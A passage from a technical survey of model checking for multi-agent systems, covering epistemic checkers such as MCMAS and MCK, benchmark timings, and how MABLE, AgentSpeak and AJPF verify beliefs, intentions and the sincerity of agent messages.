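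The knowledge step also works on diagrams. The checker takes the diagram for "p is false", removes every variable outside agent i's local state, and intersects the result with the reachable states. The intersection contains every reachable state that the agent can't distinguish from one where p is false. The agent knows p in the remaining reachable states. MCMAS uses this method because building the complete relation between indistinguishable states usually takes too long.

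Bounded model checking instead translates the question "is there a violation within k steps?" into propositional logic, passes it to a general-purpose solver, and increases k if the answer is no. Two runs of one step each are enough to show the violation in the early acknowledgement case, because the acknowledgement arrives in both runs but the bit is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The method can find shallow errors without exploring the whole model, but to show that there are no errors, it may have to increase k to the model's maximum depth. Woźna, Lomuscio and Penczek tested it on this protocol with faults.

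### How large a system can the tools handle?

The two main tools based on decision diagrams are MCK and MCMAS. Lomuscio and Penczek describe MCK as the first model checker for knowledge and time. An MCMAS user describes each agent by its variables, its possible actions, a protocol that lists the actions allowed in each local state, and rules for how the variables change.

A common benchmark is David Chaum's dining cryptographers puzzle. Either one of the cryptographers or their employer has anonymously paid for dinner. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then says whether the two coins they can see match, but one who paid says the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements shows that a cryptographer paid, but not which one. The checker has to confirm that a cryptographer who didn't pay learns either that none of them paid or that one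 of the others did, without learning who.

Lomuscio and colleagues ran three checkers on this problem, using a 2.3 GHz machine with 8 GB of memory. MCTK is a checker for knowledge built on the temporal model checker NuSMV.

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCTK | MCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 s | 0.13 s | 75 s |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 35 s | 13.3 hours |
| 30 | 1.5 s | 2.9 s | over 24 hours |
| 50 | 13 s | 72 s | over 24 hours |
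| 60 | 14 s | over 24 hours | over 24 hours |

MCMAS's own developers made this comparison, and MCK has improved since, so the ranking may not mean much today. MCMAS's speed is still impressive, though. Sixty coins and 61 possible payers allow about 7 × 10^19 different dinners, and MCMAS covered them all in 14 seconds.

Published state counts may include unreachable states. Lomuscio and Penczek mention state spaces of about 10^36 for eight or more cryptographers, but eight coins and nine possible payers give only 2,304 starting combinations, and the protocol determines everything after that. The larger figure presumably counts every combination of the variables' values.

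The number of agents doesn't reliably predict difficulty either. In the muddy children puzzle, children work out from each other's answers whether their own foreheads are dirty. MCMAS handled 120 children in 13 minutes with its best variable order. In another puzzle, prisoners can communicate only by switching a light on or off, and the checker must confirm that they can win their release. The fastest run with 25 prisoners took an hour and 41 minutes. When checking a purely temporal formula on a card game, MCMAS handled 14 cards but exceeded the 24-hour limit with 16.

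More recent work uses MCK to construct programs as well as check them. *Knowledge-based programs* contain instructions such as "if you know that the lens is in stock, answer yes", and implementing one means replacing the condition with an ordinary test on variables. What an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, which in turn depends on what the agents do when they know things. This circularity disappears if every agent's local state includes the time, because what an agent knows at step 5 then depends only on which states are possible at step 5, and behaviour in the earlier steps has already determined those. According to *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025), such a program has exactly one implementation in this setting, within MCK's constraints, and MCK can now find it automatically. For a language that requires senders to know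 what they assert, this would produce a seller that conforms by construction, at least in the model.

*Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) gives an algorithm for checking agents written in a notation where messages carry values, a feature Wooldridge's 1999 model lacked.

### What makes the problem harder

A model checker works quickly when it is given an explicit list of states and steps. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the list multiplied by the length of the formula, and adding knowledge to the temporal logic makes little difference.

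But engineers write programs rather than lists of states. The problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the program, which means the worst cases probably take exponential time. It is already this hard for temporal logic alone. Decision diagrams don't change the worst case, but they often avoid it when the system has a regular structure.

Agents that remember everything are even harder to check. So far, a local state has contained only the present values of an agent's variables. Under *perfect recall*, it contains the agent's whole history. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) describes MCK's version, in which the local state is the sequence of all values the agent has observed. This sequence grows at every step, so even a system with six global states can give an agent infinitely many local states. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge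 and Time* states more generally that perfect recall needs an unbounded number of local states.

A checker can often replace the history with a summary. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) explains that the checker need only keep the current state, what the agent can currently observe, and the set of states the agent considers possible. But n states have 2^n subsets, and formulas about what one agent knows of another's knowledge need more elaborate summaries, which can add another exponential for each level of nesting. Ron van der Meyden and Nikolay Shilov (1999) showed that when the language includes "knows" and "until", no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time required. Adding common knowledge makes the problem undecidable. In 2015, MCK supported perfect recall only for a single agent.

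Perfect recall suits questions about security, since an eavesdropper may keep a log of everything. It is less suitable for judging whether a seller knows what it asserts. A seller that has overwritten its record of a sale can't use that record to decide what to say, but under perfect recall it would still count as knowing about the sale.

### Where do the accessibility relations come from?

MCMAS uses the agents' variables to work out which states an agent considers possible, so the user doesn't have to specify them. A positive result therefore applies to the actual program if the model matches it. A fault left out of the model can invalidate the result, as happened with the early acknowledgement.

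For some kinds of system, a compiler can produce the model. Lomuscio and colleagues describe one for WS-BPEL, an industrial language for combining web services. They applied it to a procurement contract with about a million reachable states. In a few seconds, MCMAS could confirm, for example, that as long as the client keeps to the contract, it knows that either the system is correctly installed or some third party will face a penalty. The result still depends on the compiler being correct and on the description of everything outside the program.

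An engineer who is unsure about the environment can add doubtful possibilities to the model. Extra states can only reduce what an agent knows, so if the seller knows that the lens is in stock in a model that allows for a slow clerk, it also knows this in a shop with a fast one. But extra states can also make an agent look more ignorant than it is, so a cryptographer who can identify the payer might appear unable to. The same problem affects Wooldridge's rule that an agent may ask only about what it doesn't know, and the part of FIPA's "inform" that requires the sender to lack a belief about the receiver.

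Earlier methods for belief and intention required more input from the user. Rao and Georgeff's *A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (1993) gave model-checking algorithms for propositional versions of their BDI logics, which have separate relations for belief, goals and intention. It showed that checking takes linear time for one of the logics and polynomial time for another. These results assume that the worlds and all three relations are given as input.

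The designer in the earlier example stipulates that the seller believes the lens is in stock exactly while it is saying so. If the designer enters this rule as the belief relation, the checker will correctly report that every "in stock" message is sincere. That result is true of the structure the checker received, but nothing connects the structure's belief relation to how the program works. The method is useful for testing conformance only if there is an independent rule for deriving the relations from the program.

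Massimo Benerecetti, Fausto Giunchiglia and Luciano Serafini (1999) partly achieved this in *A Model Checking Algorithm for Multiagent Systems*, which describes beliefs with nested finite-state machines. In the shop example, the outer machine describes the actual system, a second describes the shop as the seller believes it to be, and a third describes what the seller believes the buyer believes. Certain belief statements, such as "the seller believes that the lens is in stock", are ordinary variables of the outer machine.

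When this variable is true, the checker selects the reachable states of the seller's machine in which the lens is in stock. The seller then believes whatever is true in all of them. For example, if every lens in stock has a price in the seller's machine, the seller also believes that this lens has a price, although no variable records that belief. The method allows false beliefs, because the seller's machine needn't agree with the outer one.

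The checker thus computes the accessibility relation, but from belief variables and inner machines that the designer has written. A positive result shows that these fit together as claimed. The result applies to the seller's program only if something in the program changes exactly when the variable for "the seller believes that the lens is in stock" changes. Whether a stock count in an ordinary program meets this condition is open to dispute, but a program written in a language with explicit beliefs has a data entry that can serve as the variable.

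## Can message conformance be checked when beliefs and intentions are data in the program?

Some programming languages give every agent a data structure called its beliefs, and the language definition specifies what enters it and when. The condition on a message can then refer to this structure and be tested with only a lookup. Two such languages, MABLE and AgentSpeak, also have definitions of message types, and researchers have connected both to model checkers.

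### Beliefs as nested sets of facts

Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, give the fullest description of MABLE, which Huget and Wooldridge had already used in 2004 to check message semantics. A MABLE program looks much like C, with loops, conditions and integer variables. Each agent also has beliefs, desires and intentions, which are sets of facts about the variables. The sets can be nested, so agent 2's beliefs can include a set that represents agent 1's beliefs. Suppose agent 2 executes a line with this condition:

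```
(believe agent1 (a == 10))
```

The program looks in agent 2's belief set for the set that represents agent 1's beliefs, then checks whether that set contains the fact a == 10. The condition is true if it does, regardless of what agent 1 actually believes.

An agent acquires a belief by executing an "assert" statement, by observing or changing a variable, or by receiving a message. The compiler represents each fact that appears inside a belief with a separate yes-or-no variable. The published translation does not connect these variables, so an agent that has asserted a == 10 need not believe a > 5, and it could also assert a == 11. Such beliefs violate the closure and consistency principles of KD45, the logic that FIPA uses, with the advantage that agents are not logically omniscient.

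### Message meanings in a separate file

The developer defines the performatives in a file of their own, separate from the agents' programs. A definition has three lines:

```
i: inform(j, phi)
   (believe i phi)
   (believe j (intend i (believe j phi)))
```

The first line gives the sender, the performative, the receiver and the content. The second is the precondition, and an agent that executes a "send" waits until it believes this condition holds. The third is the postcondition, which becomes true when the receiver takes in the message. Wooldridge and colleagues use three versions of "inform" without changing the agents' programs.

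| Precondition | Postcondition | Resulting agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (always true) | j believes that i intends j to believe φ | the sender may say anything; the receiver is sceptical |
| i believes φ | j believes that i intends j to believe φ | the sender is sincere; the receiver is sceptical |
| i believes φ | j believes φ | the sender is sincere; the receiver is credulous |

None of these includes the second half of FIPA's precondition, that the sender must not believe the receiver already has an opinion. A developer could add most of this condition, although MABLE has no operator for FIPA's "leans towards". Leaving the condition out has the advantage of allowing the closing message at $5.

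### From a claim about beliefs to a search

To test for sincerity, the developer adds a claim to the program:

```
[] ( (happens agent1 send(inform agent2 of (a == 10));)
     -> (believe agent1 (a == 10)) )
```

The box means "at every moment", and "happens" is true when the given statement is the next one that the agent will execute. The claim is therefore that agent 1 believes a == 10 whenever it is about to inform agent 2 of this. SPIN, the model checker that MABLE uses, accepts linear temporal logic, which has "always", "eventually" and "until" but no beliefs. The compiler has to remove everything else:

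1. It replaces "for every agent" with a conjunction that has one clause per agent, and "for some agent" with a disjunction. This works because all the domains are finite.
2. It replaces each belief, desire or intention with a test on the corresponding data structure.
3. It replaces each comparison, such as a == 10, with a yes-or-no variable that has the same truth value.
4. For each "happens", it finds the statement in the agent's code, inserts a line just before it that raises a flag, and inserts a line just after it that lowers the flag.

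The claim above becomes "at every moment, if the flag is up, the entry is there". The compiler also translates the agents into SPIN's modelling language, and SPIN searches all their runs for a violation. Since nested beliefs greatly enlarge the state space, the compiler generates them only where they are needed.

None of this uses accessibility relations. The designer supplies only the program, and the programming language determines which part of the program's memory counts as its beliefs.

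### Testing sincerity and enforcing it

In the first case study, each of two agents asserts three beliefs, picks one and sends it to the other. SPIN confirmed the claim above. Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the line that gives agent 1 the belief that a == 10 and set the precondition of "inform" to 1. When they ran the check again, the claim failed because agent 1 could now send something it didn't believe.

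They had to change the precondition because a strict one prevents the violation. If "inform" requires belief, an agent without the belief stops at the "send" statement and waits, perhaps forever. In this program, agent 2 would then also stop, waiting for a message that never comes. A strict precondition thus makes every message sincere, but it doesn't show whether the programmer wrote an honest agent. To find out, one has to set the precondition to 1 and check the claim.

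Checking the claim with a strict precondition could even give a misleading result. The flag for "happens" is set before the "send" statement, so if the compiler works as described, the flag stays set while the agent waits for a belief it doesn't have. SPIN would then report a violation although the agent has sent nothing. It would be more accurate to set the flag only when the message is sent.

The guarantee also depends on developers keeping the guard when they turn the design into a product. Wooldridge and colleagues planned to generate Java code from MABLE programs that had passed the check. They wrote that one could then "plausibly (if not entirely accurately)" claim that the Java system respects FIPA's semantics.

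One can check the rational effect of a message in a similar way. With credulous receivers, MABLE confirmed that whenever agent 1 informs agent 2 that a == 10, agent 2 eventually believes it. With sceptical receivers, the result depends on the receiver's program. As printed, agent 2's program does nothing with the messages it receives, so agent 2 would never come to believe a == 10.

### A stale belief

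MABLE has two kinds of variable outside the agents. All agents always have correct beliefs about a "shared" variable. To learn the value of a "global" variable, an agent must execute an "observe" statement, which updates its belief once. If another agent changes the variable afterwards, the belief becomes out of date. Suppose x is a global variable:

| Step | Actual value of x | Agent 1 believes | Agent 2 believes |
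|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 observes x | 10 | x == 10 | nothing about x |
| Agent 2 sets x to 11 | 11 | x == 10 | x == 11 |
| Agent 1 informs agent 2 that x == 10 | 11 | x == 10 | depends on the postcondition |

Agent 1's message is false, but it satisfies the precondition "i believes φ" because the entry x == 10 is still in the agent's belief set. The message is therefore sincere under MABLE's notion of belief.

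If agent 1 sent the message, it would break the rule in Wooldridge's 1999 language that senders must know what they assert. Nothing in agent 1 changes when agent 2 sets x to 11, so agent 1 can't tell whether this has happened. It would therefore break the rule even if it sent the message before agent 2 acted, while x was still 10.

The claim language can refer to both the real value of x and beliefs about it, so the developer can check two claims: that agent 1 believes x == 10 whenever it sends the message, and that x is actually 10 whenever it does. SPIN would confirm the first and refute the second, with the run in the table as its counterexample. Together, the two results let the developer distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

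Agent 1 could avoid the mistake with a lock. If no agent may change x without the lock, and agent 1 holds it from when it observes x until it has sent the message, then agent 1 knows that x is 10 when it sends. However, MABLE delivers messages asynchronously, so x may have changed by the time agent 2 reads the message.

Under the credulous definition, the last step makes agent 2 believe that x == 10. Agent 2 already believes that x == 11 because it set the value itself, and the published description has no step that removes either belief.

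### The Contract Net claims

The second, larger case study models the Contract Net protocol, in which a manager announces a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager awards it to one of them. The MABLE version has about 250 lines, with one manager and two bidders. The task has size 10 and pays 5. Each bidder can handle a maximum size of 8, 10 or 15 and wants a payment of at least 2, 5, 7, 8 or 10, which gives 225 starting combinations for the pair. A bidder refuses if the task is too large, accepts if the payment is high enough, and otherwise offers to do the task for its own price.

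Wooldridge and colleagues formulated two claims and report that verifying each took about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC with 256 MB of memory. The first claim is that after the manager announces the task, some agent will eventually receive it. But if both bidders can handle only size 8, both refuse, and in the printed code the manager then makes no award. This happens in 25 of the 225 combinations, so the claim should have failed verification.

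The printed code has another fault. If the first bidder accepts and the second asks for more money, the manager's loop for comparing bids never gets past the second bid, so no award follows in these 24 combinations either. Checking the formal claim would not reveal this fault, because the claim requires only that some bidder's next statement is eventually "receive the award", and the first bidder reaches that statement and waits there.

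The second claim is that the task will eventually be performed at a different reward. As worded, this is false whenever a bidder accepts the offered payment of 5. But the formula requires only that the task's reward be less than a variable called max_value at some point. The manager sets this variable to 65,535 before it looks at the bids, so the formula is true on every run, including those where both bidders refuse.

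The researchers may have run a different program from the printed one. Even so, a checker can only confirm the formula it receives, and someone has to make sure the formula matches the sentence. Neither claim mentions a belief or an intention, so the evidence that MABLE can check mental claims comes from the much smaller first study.

### Receiving a message in AgentSpeak

AgentSpeak started from existing practice. Rao observed in 1996 that implemented BDI systems treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures and not as modal operators, and he designed a language with a formal semantics for such systems. An AgentSpeak agent has a belief base, which is a set of facts, and a library of plans. A plan has a triggering event, a context that must follow from the agent's beliefs, and a body of things to do. Vieira and colleagues give an example in which a robot in a helicopter, r1,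 watches a burning building for a commander, r2. Its plan amounts to this:

```
+spreading(D) : commander(R)
   <- .send(R, tell, spreading(D)).
```

When r1 comes to believe that the fire is spreading in direction D, and believes that R is the commander, it tells R about the fire. To execute a plan, the agent adds a copy of the plan to its set of intentions. Each intention is a stack of these copies, with plans for subgoals on top of the plans that need them.

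Rao's original language had no messages. Vieira and colleagues added nine performatives and defined them mainly by what happens in the receiver. Each rule states when the interpreter may take a certain step and what that step changes. The rule for a "tell" that doesn't answer an earlier question is, in slightly reworded form:

```
Tell
  if    the agent selects <mid, s, Tell, b> from its inbox
  and   SocAcc(s, Tell, b)
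  then  remove the message from the inbox
        add b[s] to the belief base
        add the event +b[s]
```

Here mid is the message's identifier, s is the sender and b is the content. The label [s] records who the belief came from. SocAcc, short for "socially acceptable", is a function that the receiver's designer writes, and it can take into account who sent the message, its type and its content. The rule for "achieve", which asks the receiver to bring about g, is shorter:

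```
Achieve
  if    the agent selects <mid, s, Achieve, g> from its inbox
  and   SocAcc(s, Achieve, g)
  then  remove the message from the inbox
        add the event +!g
```

The exclamation mark means that g is a goal. If SocAcc is false for a message of any type, the interpreter discards the message and changes nothing else.

Suppose r1 sees the fire spreading south and tells r2. If r2 accepts the message, it adds spreading(south)[r1] to its belief base. The new event triggers a plan in which r2 asks r3, the robot closest to the fire, to achieve fight_post(r3, south), which means taking up a position in the south. SocAcc for r3 would probably consider the firefighters' ranks. If it returns true, r3 has a new event but doesn't yet intend anything. It needs a plan that handles this kind of goal and whose context holds, and its programmer may have written one that merely replies that r3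 can't come. The receiver can therefore turn down a request when it filters its messages or when it chooses a plan.

The "tell" rule adds every accepted message to the agent's beliefs, even if some contradict each other. Alechina, Bordini and colleagues write in *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak* that communication is one of several additions to AgentSpeak that make belief revision necessary, and they propose a polynomial-time algorithm for revising beliefs.

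### No sincerity condition on the sender

The rule for sending a "tell" has no condition on the sender's beliefs, so the interpreter puts the message in the outbox when the agent reaches the statement. An AgentSpeak seller can tell a buyer that the lens is in stock without believing it. The buyer's resulting belief is labelled [seller], but, as Vieira and colleagues acknowledge, this label is only an indication that the seller believed the claim, unless something else guarantees the seller's honesty.

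When an agent receives "ask-if" with the content b and accepts the question, however, the interpreter composes the reply. It sends "tell" if b follows from the belief base and "untell" if it doesn't. The programmer can't insert a lie, so these replies are sincere by construction, but they aren't very informative. A seller that believes the lens is gone and a seller that has no information about the lens both reply "untell". A seller that has the information only from an unreliable supplier replies "tell", and the buyer records only the seller as the source.

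A programmer who wants every "tell" to be sincere could make the content part of the plan's context. Here is such a plan for the shop:

```
+query(B) : in_stock(lens)
   <- .send(B, tell, in_stock(lens)).
```

But the interpreter tests the context when it chooses the plan, and it may execute other intentions before it returns to this one. In the meantime the agent may perceive that the last lens is gone and delete the belief, but it will still send the message. A short test may never produce this order of events, whereas a model checker would find it.

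A strict sincerity check would also reject messages that look harmless. Vieira and colleagues show how an agent can give feedback on a task another agent has delegated to it. In its plan, the agent first tells the other agent "agreedToDo(G)", then pursues G, and finally tells it "finishedDoing(G)". The plan never adds either fact to the agent's own belief base, so both messages are insincere if sincerity requires the belief base to contain the message's content. The programmer could satisfy the check by storing each fact before sending it, which would change nothing else in this plan.

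None of the language's nine performatives commits the sender to an action, so the promise in the example, "agreedToDo(G)", is an ordinary "tell". The definition of the message doesn't require the sender to intend G.

### What counts as an intention?

If a standard did require an intention, someone would have to specify where to look for it in an AgentSpeak agent. The set of intentions is not enough, because the interpreter sometimes moves an agent's plans out of it. When a plan reaches a subgoal, the interpreter removes the whole stack of plans from the set and stores it with the new event until the agent has chosen a plan for the subgoal. When an agent asks a question, the interpreter moves its intention to a separate list until the answer arrives. If only the set counted, r3 would not count as intending to go south while it waited for directions.

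Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, defined belief, desire and intention in terms of AgentSpeak's operational rules. They then worked out which of nine principles the language satisfies. Rao and Georgeff had derived these principles from Bratman's asymmetry thesis, which holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will.

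The second half of the thesis fits AgentSpeak well, because r3 can carry out a plan to reach its post without any entry that predicts success. The first half is less clear. The belief base contains only positive facts, so if believing "not p" requires an entry, an agent can never believe that it will fail, and the first half holds trivially. A plan's context may also contain "not p", which is true when p is absent from the belief base. If this counts as believing that p is false, most agents with the goal p believe that p is false, since otherwise they wouldn't need to pursue it. The belief and the intention don't conflict if the belief is about the present and the intention is about the future, but the entries don't include times.

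AgentSpeak's intentions also differ from the persistent goals that FIPA requires. Suppose r3 is heading south and needs to open a door, but has no plan for doing so. Under the published rules, the interpreter discards the event for this subgoal and the whole intention. The robot has dropped its goal without believing that it has reached the post or that it never will, so by Cohen and Levesque's definition it never had a persistent goal. (Practical interpreters treat this as a plan failure, and the programmer can write another plan to handle it.) To show that an AgentSpeak agent can sincerely "agree" in FIPA's sense, one would therefore have to show that it has a suitable plan for every subgoal that might come up.

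### Proofs and model checks for AgentSpeak

Because the rules define every step an agent takes, they can be used to prove things about its beliefs. Vieira and colleagues prove that two agents with three particular plans will eventually share a belief b, meaning that each has b in its belief base with both itself and the other agent listed as sources. The proof assumes that each agent accepts the other's messages and eventually handles every event and intention, and that no other plan interferes, for example by deleting b.

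The method for reaching agreement is rather crude. If the agent doesn't yet believe b, one of the three plans adds b to its beliefs. An agent that accepts a request to share the belief that the building is empty will therefore adopt that belief without checking whether it is true. It then tells the other agent so, and any test that only looks for the belief among the agent's stored beliefs will count the message as sincere.

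Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automated such checks in *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*. They translate AgentSpeak into the input language of SPIN, or into Java for the JPF checker. Claims about beliefs, desires and intentions become temporal formulas, as in MABLE. In the SPIN version, each plan in progress records the event that triggered it, which the checker needs to determine what the agent desires and intends.

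The translated system must be finite, so the user has to limit the number of beliefs, pending events, plans in progress and stored messages, among other things. If an agent exceeds a limit on some run, the verification stops with an error, so a limit that is too low can't silently hide a violation.

By default, the translation covers only "tell", "untell" and "achieve", and it assumes that all agents fully trust each other. A claim that r3 always receives the goal its commander sends might pass under this assumption but fail once r3 can refuse. The user should replace the default functions for trust and for the effects of messages before relying on such a result. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) later extended program model checking to several BDI languages.

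### An entry that nothing else reads

Vieira and colleagues claim that, within a BDI programming language, their approach has none of the drawbacks that Singh found in mentalistic definitions of messages. It does answer one complaint, because all inspectors who check an AgentSpeak agent's belief base to see what it believes will find the same entries. But choosing a language with a belief base doesn't rule out an agent like the one in the Avi example that has a list called "beliefs" and never reads it.

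In MABLE's first case study, agent 1 asserts that a == 10, but no line of its program uses this belief to decide anything. Even the "send" statement ignores the belief when the precondition of "inform" is 1. The printed program never assigns a value to a. The check succeeds because the programmer wrote a == 10 in both an "assert" and a "send". A dishonest designer could put a matching "assert" before every "send" and a "retract" after it, and every message would pass. This is the earlier trick of stipulating that the seller believes the lens is in stock exactly while it is saying so.

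AgentSpeak gives beliefs more to do. A new entry creates an event, which may trigger a plan. The interpreter consults the belief base when it chooses plans and when it answers questions. However, an entry influences the agent's other actions only if some plan uses it. Consider this seller:

```
in_stock(lens).
count(lens, 0).

+query(B) : in_stock(lens)
   <- .send(B, tell, in_stock(lens)).

+!dispatch(lens) : not count(lens, 0)
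   <- hand_to_courier(lens).
```

The seller tells every buyer that the lens is in stock, and it passes a sincerity check because the entry in_stock(lens) is there. But that entry only determines what the seller tells buyers. The seller will never try to dispatch a lens, because its plan for doing so depends on the count, which is zero. By McCarthy's criteria, which tie beliefs to what a machine does, the seller believes that the lens is gone.

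An auditor could look for such entries by deleting one and checking whether anything changes apart from the agent's messages. In this case, nothing else would change. The test is too strict as a general rule, because an agent that only gives out information, such as a telephone directory, only sends messages. The auditor could also use a model checker to check that the seller's belief base never contains both in_stock(lens) and count(lens, 0). The check would fail in the first state, but somebody has to know which entries to compare.

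The seller's designer could prevent that comparison by moving the count out of the belief base. AgentSpeak's semantics doesn't specify what a basic action such as hand_to_courier does, so the action could check its own stock record and do nothing when no lens is left. The belief base would then contain no contradiction. To find the record that controls the shipments, the auditor would have to read the code behind the action, where nothing is labelled "belief".

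## What has been proved about the decisions of belief-desire-intention programs?

The AgentSpeak seller could escape inspection by keeping its real stock record in the code behind an action. Robot builders often divide their software in much the same place, though not to avoid inspection. A small BDI program decides whether to change lane or turn back, and ordinary control software works the wheels. The BDI program may then need only a few dozen plans, which is sometimes few enough for a model checker to explore every decision the program could make. Researchers have done this for unmanned aircraft, convoys of vehicles and an inspection robot, mainly using the programming language Gwendolen, the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) library and the model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF).

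### One checker for several languages

The earlier translations of AgentSpeak for model checkers worked only for that language, so every other BDI language would have needed its own. The AIL, a set of Java classes for building interpreters, avoids much of this work. It provides belief bases, plans, intentions and mailboxes, along with rules for how they change. To check programs in another language, a developer assembles these parts into that language's reasoning cycle, the loop in which an agent perceives, selects an intention, selects a plan and carries out a step.

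Dennis and colleagues needed about a week to do this for the language SAAPL and two weeks for GOAL. They then verified a system in which SAAPL and GOAL agents worked with Gwendolen agents. They didn't prove that their GOAL interpreter matches the published definition of GOAL, so strictly speaking, a result about a GOAL program applies only to the program as this interpreter runs it.

AJPF extends Java PathFinder (JPF), which runs Java programs on a virtual machine that can backtrack. When a program could continue in several ways, because its threads can run in different orders or it makes a random choice, JPF tries one continuation, then goes back and tries the next. It abandons a path when it reaches a state it has already visited. Since an AIL interpreter is a Java program, AJPF can run the agent's own code instead of a model of it.

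### What "believes" and "intends" mean in AJPF

A property for AJPF combines statements about agents with the usual operators for time, such as □ ("always") and ◊ ("eventually"). Dennis and colleagues define the basic statements as follows, where a is an agent:

| Statement | True when |
|---|---|
| B(a, f), "a believes f" | f follows from a's belief base, according to the interpreter's own inference procedure |
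| G(a, f), "a has goal f" | f is among the goals that a has committed to |
| I(a, f), "a intends f" | f is among those goals, and a has selected a plan for it |
| A(a, f), "a does f" | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a performed it |
| P(f) | f is a percept that holds in the environment |

By default, the inference procedure uses Prolog-style rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The shop's seller can therefore believe that no lens is left even if no plan has ever queried this, but it believes only what its rules can derive from its entries. This is a sensible compromise between believing only the entries themselves and believing everything they logically imply (logical omniscience).

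The interpreter uses the same procedure to test the conditions on plans, so an inspector and the agent always get the same answer about whether f follows from the belief base. A dishonest designer can still add an entry that no plan uses, and AJPF will count it as a belief.

An agent with a goal intends to achieve it only once it has selected a plan. The AIL represents an intention as a stack of rows, each with an event, a step and a condition on the step. When a cleaning robot adopts the goal "clean", its stack has a single row, with a marker for "no plan yet" in place of a step. At this point G (the robot has the goal) is true and I (the robot intends to achieve it) is false. When the robot selects a plan, the interpreter replaces this row with two others, one for going to the dirty room and one for vacuuming it, and I becomes true as well.

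This kind of intention is a fact about one moment, whereas FIPA's "agree" requires a persistent goal. A designer can add the persistence with an operator for time. Let d be "the lens is with the courier":

```
□( G(seller, d) → ( G(seller, d) W (B(seller, d) ∨ B(seller, impossible)) ) )
```

W is the weak "until", so the seller must keep the goal unless it comes to believe that it has succeeded or that it can't succeed. AJPF can check this on every run of a finite program. The second half of FIPA's "inform" is harder to check because it concerns the sender's beliefs about the receiver's beliefs, and the property language doesn't allow one agent's beliefs inside another's. The designer would have to store "the buyer has an opinion on this" as an ordinary fact.

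### A rover with one plan

Suppose a rover has the goal of being at its next waypoint, and this is its only plan for getting there:

```
+!at_next [achieve] : {~B obstacle}
   <- perf(move_forward), *at_next;
```

The plan is available when the rover has adopted the goal at_next and doesn't believe there is an obstacle. The rover starts to move and then waits, as the asterisk indicates, until it believes it has arrived. Its designer wants to prove that it never intends to reach the waypoint while it believes there is an obstacle:

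```
□( B(rover, obstacle) → ¬I(rover, at_next) )
```

AJPF negates the property, which gives "at some moment, the rover believes there is an obstacle and intends at_next". It turns the negation into an automaton that recognises runs that violate the property. The automaton has two states, "nothing wrong yet" and "violated". AJPF then alternates between the program and the automaton. After the interpreter completes each reasoning cycle, the automaton takes a step that depends on what the rover now believes and intends. AJPF therefore explores pairs, each with a state of the program and a state of the automaton. If it reaches a pair from which no violation is possible, it can drop that path.

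Here is one run, without the cycles in which nothing relevant changes:

| Rover perceives | Believes obstacle? | Has goal at_next? | Intends at_next? | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | yes | yes | nothing wrong yet |
| an obstacle | yes | yes | yes | violated |

The property fails. As in AgentSpeak, the interpreter doesn't test a plan's condition again once the agent has selected the plan. (If the obstacle had been there from the start, the rover would have had the goal but no plan, and hence no intention.) The designer could add a plan for this case:

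```
+obstacle : {G at_next [achieve]}
   <- perf(stop), -!at_next [achieve];
```

The rover now stops and gives up the goal. The original property may still fail, depending on the interpreter, because the rover has to believe there is an obstacle before it can react. AJPF normally checks properties only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so if the rover acquired the belief and dropped the goal within one cycle, AJPF would never check a state in which it had both. A more reasonable requirement is that whenever the rover believes there is an obstacle, it eventually stops intending to go on.

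An alternative property, that the rover never *does* move_forward while it believes there is an obstacle, also fails in the second row of the table when written in AJPF's language. The rover moved before it saw anything, but A(rover, move_forward) stays true until some other action changes the environment, so the formula doesn't distinguish this from moving afterwards.

### Sharing tasks

In *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (2008), Bordini, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF on a version of the Contract Net protocol, which MABLE's developers had also tried. This version has no payment. An agent that can't achieve a goal itself asks the others, and they reply only with a proposal or an apology. Bordini and colleagues checked versions with two and three agents for properties such as "eventually the agent believes that its goal is achieved".

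Dennis and colleagues later reported state counts for three agents and one goal, g:

| Property | States |
|---|---|
| agent 1 eventually believes g | 152 |
| g eventually holds in the environment | 106 |
| agent 2 or agent 3 eventually has the goal g | 79 |
| agent 2 or agent 3 eventually intends g | 79 |
| whenever agent 2 has the goal g, it eventually does g | 281 |

The first two rows address different questions. A designer can use P to check whether a belief is true, but only in the Java program that stands in for the world. Checking a sixth property in this experiment took 294 states. None of the six properties covers whether a proposal is sincere, but the 2008 program looks fairly safe in this respect because an agent sends a proposal only through a plan that requires it to believe it can do the task.

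These numbers are very small for model checking, partly because AJPF treats each long stretch of the interpreter's work as a single step. When Bordini and colleagues checked a one-agent program that picks up an object, plain JPF visited 11,080 states in seven minutes and AJPF visited 11 in four seconds.

Each state is expensive, though. Dennis and colleagues took an older AgentSpeak program in which two robots find and burn rubbish on a grid, rewrote it in Gwendolen, and compared their result with published ones for the same property:

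| Checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| JPF, earlier AgentSpeak version | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

SPIN processed about 5,000 states a second, while AJPF took more than a second per state. JPF changed between the two studies, so the last two rows aren't strictly comparable, but SPIN's advantage is far too large for that change to explain. With AJPF, however, nobody has to rewrite the agent in SPIN's language and hope that the two versions match.

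### Rules of the Air

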